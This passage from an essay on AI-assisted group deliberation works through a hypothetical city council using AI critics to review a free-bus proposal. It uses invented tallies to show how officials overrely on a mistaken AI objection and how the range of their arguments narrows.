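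This design has two less obvious drawbacks. The person doing the filtering may throw out objections she dislikes, so she should remove them only for a stated reason, such as a source that doesn't exist. The second drawback is that a critic can't quote something the writer left out. The errors that every AI system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions, so critics already seem bad at noticing omissions, and a strict rule about quotations could make them worse. It would be better to let a critic quote the claim that depends on the missing information.

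### A worked example for a team

Suppose six officials in Marta's city have to decide whether to make buses free. A procedure that combines these designs could go like this:

1. **First judgments.** Each official privately writes down a vote (for, against or unsure), a level of confidence and a main reason, without using AI.
2. **Objections.** One AI critic looks for factual errors and another for overlooked consequences. They examine the proposal and all six reasons, including those of the minority. Each objection has to quote the proposal or a source.
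3. **Filtering.** A colleague outside the team removes duplicates and any objection whose source doesn't contain the quoted words.
4. **Written replies.** The officials read each objection alongside the best AI-written answer to it. Before any discussion, they each write down whether they accept the objection and why.
5. **Final votes.** The team discusses the replies. Everyone then votes privately again and gives a main reason.
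6. **Later check.** Someone who hasn't seen the replies finds out which objections were right.

*Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar sequence for classrooms. Students draft privately while an AI asks them questions, then post their arguments to a shared map that shows where they agree and disagree. Bhatia and colleagues have not yet evaluated this design, and nobody has tested the six-step version either.

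All the numbers that follow are invented. Five objections survive the filter, and the later check finds that three were right:

| Objection | Later check | Officials who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Parking charges raised $3 million last year, not $4 million | Right | 6 |
| The last bus leaves the industrial park before the late shift ends | Right | 5 |
| The budget has no money for extra buses if more people ride | Right | 4 |
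| The city would lose its state grant if it stopped charging fares | Wrong: small cities are exempt | 5 |
| Most passengers already travel free | Wrong: the survey covered only pensioners | 1 |

The officials' main reasons change as follows:

| Official | First judgment | Final vote |
|---|---|---|
| Anita | For: poor residents could reach jobs | For: poor residents could reach jobs |
| Bruno | For: there would be fewer cars | Against: the city would lose its grant |
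| Carla | For: fares cost too much to collect | Against: the city would lose its grant |
| Daniel | For: poor residents could reach jobs | Against: the city would lose its grant |
| Esther | Against: the money should buy more frequent buses | Against: the money should buy more frequent buses |
| Femi | Unsure: parking charges may not cover the cost | Against: the city would lose its grant |

The team can then draw up a tally:

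| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Right objections accepted | 15 of 18 replies (83%) |
| Wrong objections accepted | 6 of 12 replies (50%) |
| Distinct main arguments before | 5 |
| Distinct main arguments after | 3 |

The second row shows overreliance. The officials accepted right objections more often than wrong ones, but they accepted half of the wrong ones. Five of those six mistakes concerned the grant. The critic had quoted a real sentence from the state's rules, so the objection passed the filter. Only Anita read the next paragraph, which exempts small cities. No one had mentioned the grant in the first judgments, before the AI raised it.

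The last two rows show narrowing. The drop from five arguments to three understates it, because four of the six officials now give the same reason. By the measure used earlier for the five letter writers, the chance that two randomly picked arguments differ has fallen from 0.78 to 0.50. In this case the narrowing and the overreliance have the same cause. A proposal that began with four votes in favour lost five to one because of a mistaken objection.

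Overreliance and narrowing can also occur separately. If the four officials had rejected the grant objection and all given the early last bus as their main reason, their reasoning would have narrowed just as much, but they would not have overrelied on the AI and might have made a better decision as a result. If they had each accepted a different wrong objection from the AI, they would have overrelied on it, but their reasons would still have varied. A count of final votes would miss these distinctions. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most research on overreliance has used multiple-choice decisions, where each answer is either right or wrong.

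Two wrong objections are too few to judge a team by, so the officials would need to add up results from at least a dozen decisions. They should make some of those decisions without AI, because discussion alone can also reduce the number of arguments. Objections that nobody can mark as right or wrong, such as a claim that free buses would be unfair to drivers, should stay out of the first two rows.

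The team can also use the tally to decide what to change. If the team keeps accepting wrong objections, whoever filters the objections could read the source text around each quotation. If its range of arguments keeps narrowing, each official could receive objections from different critics before seeing the full list.
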